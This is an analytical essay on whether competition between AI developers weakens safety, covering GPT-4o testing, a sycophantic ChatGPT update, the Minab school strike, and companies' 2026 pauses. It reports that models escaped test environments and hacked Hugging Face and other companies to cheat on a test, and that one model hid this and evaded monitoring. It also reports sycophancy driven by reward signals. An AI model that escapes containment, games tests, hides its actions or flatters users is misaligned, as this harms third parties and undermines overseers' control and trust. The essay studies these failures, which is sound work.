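OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model for text, speech and images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google, and that safety staff worked up to 20 hours a day during the nine days they had. OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

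OpenAI concluded from the hurried tests that GPT-4o was safe to release. According to the Journal, a later analysis found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its safety report that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", only just above "low", and the company's rules allowed release at that rating. On OpenAI's account, then, more time would not have changed the decision. OpenAI did postpone GPT-4o's new voice feature in June 2024, saying that it had to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content and to prepare its computers for the demand.

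In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for assessments that had once taken months. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, whereas some testers of a new model, o3, had less than a week. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Critics also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical".

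Less time does not have to mean weaker tests. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The chance that n independent test conversations will reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, the chance of it appearing at least once is about 10% in 1,000 test conversations, 63% in 10,000, and 95% in 30,000. A team whose software runs 30,000 conversations in a week is therefore more likely to find the fault than one that takes three months over 10,000, provided the software detects it when it appears. Automation helps least with problems that nobody has thought of, where testers mostly need time to explore.

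The date of the GPT-4o launch could by itself be a coincidence. The employees' accounts make the link with Google more likely, though most of the employees were anonymous and some may have had grievances. Comparing an OpenAI test plan from early 2024 with the tests staff had finished by 13 May would show whether OpenAI dropped any, and its internal messages about the launch date would show whether it chose the date because of Google's conference.

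### The update that flattered its users

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI gave them a new version of GPT-4o that was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had already explicitly discouraged sycophancy in its published description of how its models should behave.

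OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT flatter users. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change looked like an improvement when staff examined it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

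A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The result switches when the share passes one third. If two changes each moved 20% of the weight towards what users enjoy, the candid answer would still win when staff tested each change separately, but the flattering answer would win when both were applied.

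OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. The automated tests looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off, mainly because of its tone. OpenAI's managers had to choose between these impressions and the good results, and they released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

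The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just used those ratings to train the model, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on what users liked, but they carried less weight because nobody could quantify them. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch also could not quantify their concerns.

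OpenAI watched the results for two days. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a launch even when the metrics were good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned volunteer trials for some updates, and promised to announce even small ones. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the longer one to a good "postmortem", the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

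A company's account of its own mistake may leave things out. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that the A/B test had also shown that users were more likely to return to the new version every day, and that the staff responsible for the model's behaviour had discussed its sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI's review says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Better tests help when a company misses a problem, but if it sees the problem and prefers the growth figures, its incentives need to change.

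The flattery incident is strong evidence of a systemic cause, since OpenAI traced the fault to its choice of reward signals and the way it weighed the evidence. It is much weaker evidence of competitive pressure, because OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its review, and a monopolist might also train its product to please users. The minutes of the launch decision, and any user-growth targets the decision-makers had to meet, would show whether rivals influenced the decision.

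The withdrawal is a good example of commercial interest making a system safer. The fault was obvious to users, many of them mocked it in public, and OpenAI could easily go back to an older version. OpenAI didn't need a regulator to order it. But this worked because customers disliked the fault. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, so many users complained of losing a companion that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Some of the people most at risk from an agreeable chatbot may be the least likely to object to it.

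### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The conflict research group Airwars named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base on the same day. The legal website Just Security notes that no other country in the war was known to use Tomahawks.

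The US government had published no findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military inquiry had provisionally found American forces responsible. KEYT, a television station, reported that, according to members of Congress, an independent general submitted a first version of the full report in April and US Central Command, which ran the campaign, held on to it. AP (2026) reported that President Trump said in June that he had not read the report and did not think "it was us". In October *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the partisan site Crust News, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would release nothing before the elections of 3 November.

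In the war on Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Senior officials said it helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank (*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*).

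Press reports give three causes for the strike on the school: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The evidence is strongest for outdated intelligence. The United States had once classified the building as part of the naval base. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, and recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that Iranian business listings included the school. In Leveson's terms, the feedback existed but did not reach the people who could have taken the school off the target list.

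Three unnamed sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target software had displayed alerts that old intelligence needed checking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said senior officers disregarded the alerts for "expediency". If their account is right, the officers overrode a correct warning from the software.

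AI's role is the most disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and said the base was probably on a list that the military had built over decades and that lawyers and others had reviewed. But in September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that the unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's system among the causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. These accounts may all be partly true, since Maven could have taken a bad entry from a human-built database and ranked it near the top of the day's list, and busy officers could have trusted it.

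Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). In March its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had called the campaign the first large one "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by AI, according to *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because software can speed up a campaign and still pass on other people's mistakes, but each suited the company when it was made. Maven also contained Claude, a model from Anthropic. Albergotti says that Claude summarised documents, while The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know in June what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

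Other decisions had little to do with software. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians (Michigan Public, 2026). International Business Times UK reports that the unreleased review lists this cut among the causes. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab alongside earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, including one in 2015 on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), rejects the description of Minab as "a blameless mistake".

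AI may have increased the number of errors even if it introduced none of its own. If the share of bad entries on the list stays the same and reviewers miss them as often, ten times as many strikes will hit about ten times as many wrong targets. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. Minab would then be a small-scale example of the no-fault claim, because the software did what its designers intended but the organisation using it could not check its output.

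Commercial competition does not seem to have caused the strike, and the evidence for military competition is thin. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". But the school could not move, the United States helped choose the day the war began, and the note about the building was more than six years old. A general demand for more targets explains the failure better than a need to decide faster than Iran. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

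Arizona suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after one death, but the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March, within weeks of the strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. Central Command did tighten its procedures and now also uses AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help, because software is good at comparing old and new satellite pictures.

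Palantir may also gain a commercial reason for caution. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. If buyers start asking for them, competition between suppliers could improve these features. By November Palantir was promoting civilian protection, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this to the challenge the company would face in a divided Washington. The promotion does not prove that the product has changed.

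### Models at work inside the companies

For months before release, developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments, and also test them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters at a September 2026 briefing that these models have not necessarily had much safety testing and often run without safeguards (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but did not name one.

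In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test. They also breached a second company. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring and filters Anthropic uses on its public versions. In September OpenAI reported another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

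The hacking and, in OpenAI's case, the attempt to hide it came from the models themselves, but the companies decided to run them without the usual safeguards. This is an ordinary choice in a test, because a safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack also hides how well it can hack. That reason does not explain why the test environments were so easy to leave or why nobody was watching closely enough. It also does not apply to everyday internal work, where testers are not trying to measure the model at its most dangerous.

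None of this shows that competition was to blame. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no commercial products, also ran a test with a model's cyber safeguards off. A hurried company might well skip building a safer test environment, but so might an overconfident one. The most useful record would be a written reason for each disabled safeguard, with an estimate of the downsides of keeping it on.

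The customer pressure that made OpenAI withdraw the flattering update also does not apply to internal use, because customers never see these models and so cannot complain about them or leave. The break-in is a real example of a hazard externality, since Hugging Face bore some of the harm without having bought anything or agreed to the test. Chan added that the safety results companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used a model, so outsiders cannot rely on those either.

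### Which records would settle the cause

The evidence that something in the organisation made these systems less safe is considerably stronger than the evidence that rivals were the reason.

| Case | Evidence of a systemic cause | Evidence that rivals caused it | Records that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat and Bard | Strong | Fairly strong: an internal email, and Google's change of course | Memos on the launch dates; the Google reviewers' original assessment |
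| GPT-4o testing | Moderate: staff accounts, which OpenAI disputes | Moderate: the timing, and the same staff accounts | The original test plan; messages about the date |
| Flattering update | Strong: OpenAI's own review | Weak | Minutes of the launch decision; growth targets |
| Minab | Strong for old data, weaker for AI's part | None for commercial rivals, weak for military ones | The Pentagon report; a log of Maven's alerts and who dismissed them |
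| Internal use | Strong: the companies' own statements | Weak | Written reasons for turning safeguards off |

The money at stake, which writers often cite, cannot explain why a company was careless in one month and careful in the next, because it was present in both. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that the industry would spend more than $7 trillion over five years. Such sums give a company a reason to hurry, but also something to lose in a scandal or lawsuit. OpenAI had both incentives when it released an update and when it withdrew one.

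Lawsuits may bring out better evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over documents. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company had cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Its messages from the spring of 2024 would show whether the allegation about testing is true. To learn how often competition shortens safety testing, researchers would also need records of postponed launches, which rarely lead to lawsuits or news stories.

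## Voluntary restraint under competition, 2023 to 2026

AI companies announce some of their postponed launches, and a few have said in advance what would make them stop. These announcements can be used to test a prediction that follows from most race models, that unilateral restraint will not last. Restraint is unilateral when one developer slows down or holds back a model while its rivals are free not to. That developer bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. If the prediction is right, companies should weaken their promises once keeping them becomes expensive, and any pauses should be short. A company that kept a costly promise for a long time while close rivals went ahead would be strong evidence against it.

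### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of its kind from an AI company. It committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels largely undefined.

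*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the think tank GovAI, points out that the promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding.

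The policy did lead to real safeguards. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and later judged the cost reasonable (Anthropic, 2026). But eight days before activation, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude some threats from sophisticated insiders.

### What version 3.0 changed

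Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic would pause, subject to the exception | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic's own commitments | Modest company plans, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for a later level | A recommendation for the industry |
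| ASL-3 protections | In force | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Public goals | None in this form | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reports on risk | Mainly on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering overall risk and some unreleased models |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

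Anthropic gave up the promise mainly because it expected to face a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others did not, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument depends on how much one developer's pause would increase the risk from the others, which Anthropic does not estimate. Suppose three developers each add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 6. If one pauses, the world becomes less safe only if the other two together add more than 2 points of extra risk, perhaps because they hurry to win its customers or no longer have its research to copy. That could happen, but in Gan's race model the total risk falls when one developer slows down.

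Apart from competition, Anthropic also cited the difficulty of applying its thresholds, which was greater than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models were available. The research organisation RAND had also described its highest standard for protecting a model, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have had the same difficulties, although it could have waited longer for a solution.

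Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but still justified deployment would not have the same effect. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the danger of its models. They preferred an open change of policy to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep.

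They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before deploying its most capable models. They argued that if the problem is collective, the company should push harder for regulation. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding similar reports.

Other critics considered the change a broken promise. They can also point to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Anthropic and 15 other companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Whether or not the change was wise, it is good evidence for the prediction, because the company best known for promising to stop alone withdrew the promise before it had to stop, and named competition as a reason.

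The policy has changed several times since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It gives the same collective-action reason and again separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. The main changes are to the thresholds. The one for automated AI research now has two parts, and either is enough:

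- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed or is about to, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power grows 9-fold in a normal year (3 times the hardware and 3 times the efficiency), it grows 81-fold in a year at double speed. If this threshold is crossed, Anthropic's plan calls for ambitious security research, fuller records of AI development, alignment checks (tests of whether models behave as intended), and outside review of its Risk Reports. It does not call for a pause.

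### Two kinds of competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its policy, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

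Under Appendix A, Anthropic starts with commitments more modest than its recommendations, and would follow the stricter recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. According to Williams and Freund, it would also adopt stronger measures if it had a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better, it promises a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable.

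Under OpenAI's clause, one careless release could loosen safeguards elsewhere, and OpenAI itself would judge whether its conditions had been met. A careless rival cannot lower the existing commitments under Anthropic's clause, but nothing improves if every developer waits for the others. The two companies could remain at a low standard even if both would prefer a higher one, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that can sustain either racing or pacing. Both clauses also require a company to know what its rivals are doing. It can test a competitor's product to see which requests the model refuses, but it cannot easily inspect the competitor's defences against theft.

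### How well companies kept other promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

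The method measures public evidence of compliance, so a company that protects its models well but keeps the details secret would score badly. This matters most for security, where secrecy can be sensible. But promises that outsiders cannot check do little to reassure rivals, so a low score still indicates a problem for cooperation.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than companies' promises. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns against the race to build such systems, and the grades depend on the experts' judgement, so the ranking may be more informative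 than the letter grades.

Anthropic has begun to act on its newer promises. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how its thresholds had changed. In October the company completed a Roadmap goal ahead of the January 2027 deadline by building an automated system to look for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a comparison between the system and what outside hackers had found in the company's reward programme between April and September. A company can keep promises like these, to report and to do research, without releasing anything later than its rivals.

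### From a restricted model to a paused training run

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. These organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic therefore gave up sales of a finished product while its competitors were free to release theirs.

About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls it the first public model in the Mythos class. Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market listing earlier that month, which gave it a reason to want more customers but does not show that this was why it released the model. The release replaced a limit on who could use the technology with a safeguard that limited what they could use it for, by sending some requests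 to a weaker model.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control what it produced. They wrote that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

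The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. The statement shows that many insiders believed they were in a race, but their belief is weaker evidence that a company would lose much by slowing down, since few companies had tried.

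On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, it confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra workloads. OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

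The reason for the pause is partly on record. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI was acting on an earlier commitment in its Preparedness Framework to pause development at the Critical level. It had also just dealt with its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct response to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns.

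OpenAI's decision to stop is the best counterexample to the prediction, because competition gave it reasons to continue. Liu (2026) reports in *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the brakes"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's growth disappointed investors. Its revenue from April to June was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion.

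Liu also reports that online commenters wondered whether companies might start to use safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause. The earlier commitment and the disclosed changes to monitoring make a pure excuse less likely, but a record of how the run was going before the pause would be better evidence.

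The delay to the product was short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after it judged that the model might be critical. It said it would also rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Pachocki on the "incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI.

### The autumn of "pacing"

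On 6 September Pachocki argued that no laboratory should keep scaling up at maximum speed. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Five days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reported to have told staff that the company was open to slowing down and wanted its rivals to do the same (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also publicly supported being able to slow down, as one of the company's researchers noted when she signed the July statement.

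*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that Amodei thought a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

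He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

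Anthropic committed only to the first step, and in October it agreed to assessments by the nonprofit METR. This was a sensible place to start, since a company can admit inspectors without slowing down much, even if its rivals don't, and in race models, restraint lasts longer when rivals can detect cheating quickly. But rivals learn about each other only if they all admit inspectors and let them publish enough of what they find.

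TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links OpenAI's second pause, in late September, to an incident on 20 September in which a research model found a gap in the filters around a restricted training environment. This pause followed a specific failure, so it is weaker evidence that a company will hold back because of future danger alone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Amodei says it recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. But it sets no penalties for companies that don't comply and, as Gan pointed out, no limit on speed.

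Agreeing on a common speed is harder. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, but OpenAI was "bound to get a reality check" on how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its pledge to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, who agreed that Anthropic was inconsistent but not necessarily on what it should do instead. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt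 säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, also criticised the company, and that, according to the Financial Times, Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for it. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to safety work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports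 that Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei had recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times interprets the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to keep pace with its rivals and satisfy investors. This is plausible because a law would also bind those rivals, while the 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. Amodei calls the 14 days a first step and says the period may get longer.

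### Did anyone measurably slow down?

| Step | Announced length | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | About two months before it released a similar model | Use by selected organisations |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks | Sales of current models |
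| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each frontier model | Research using older models |

All but the first are delays to work inside the companies, measured against plans that only the companies have seen. If OpenAI or Anthropic had already expected to start late, the announced pause would overstate the real delay. It could also understate the delay, since moving 100 engineers to other work may slow a company for longer than the pause lasts.

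*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But Amodei had said in September that one or two years could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is less than an eighth of one year. A delay can therefore use up much of a company's lead and still give safety researchers little time.

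Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes that once self-improvement takes off, there will be six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level, which he considers optimistic. At 14 days each, the waiting periods would add up to at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the rule Amodei wants in law. The true delay would probably be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

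There is no public sign that progress across the industry slowed. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, just short of the doubling in version 3.4 of the company's policy. The pauses may still have had an effect, because progress might have been even faster without them, and a model whose pretraining starts in January cannot yet have influenced any measurement. To find out, researchers would need the companies' planned and actual dates for training runs and their monthly use of computing power.

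So far the record mostly fits the prediction. Companies held back for weeks or a few months, and the one open-ended pledge to pause disappeared. But the strong form of the prediction, that no company will hold back at all unless its rivals do, seems wrong.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that Anthropic should join the race because a careful company near the front can improve the others. Anthropic would show that careful practices are possible and make its rivals want to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". He does not mean that Anthropic should build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

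Recruitment is one way this could work. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. In the race models, this lowers the penalty for caution, since attracting good engineers offsets some of the disadvantage of taking a precaution.

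There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety policy may have influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union also drew on such policies, and some companies installed filters against biological weapons much like Anthropic's. It is harder to show that Anthropic's example caused these changes, since governments were also asking companies for commitments at summits.

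The measures that spread were mainly documents and safeguards that do not require a company to fall far behind. Nobody has yet shown that one developer's delay causes another to delay. OpenAI paused in August, months after Anthropic had dropped its pledge, and Anthropic announced its own delay more than three months after OpenAI's. OpenAI's pause may have made it easier for Anthropic to act, but both companies had also seen dangerous incidents during their own tests.

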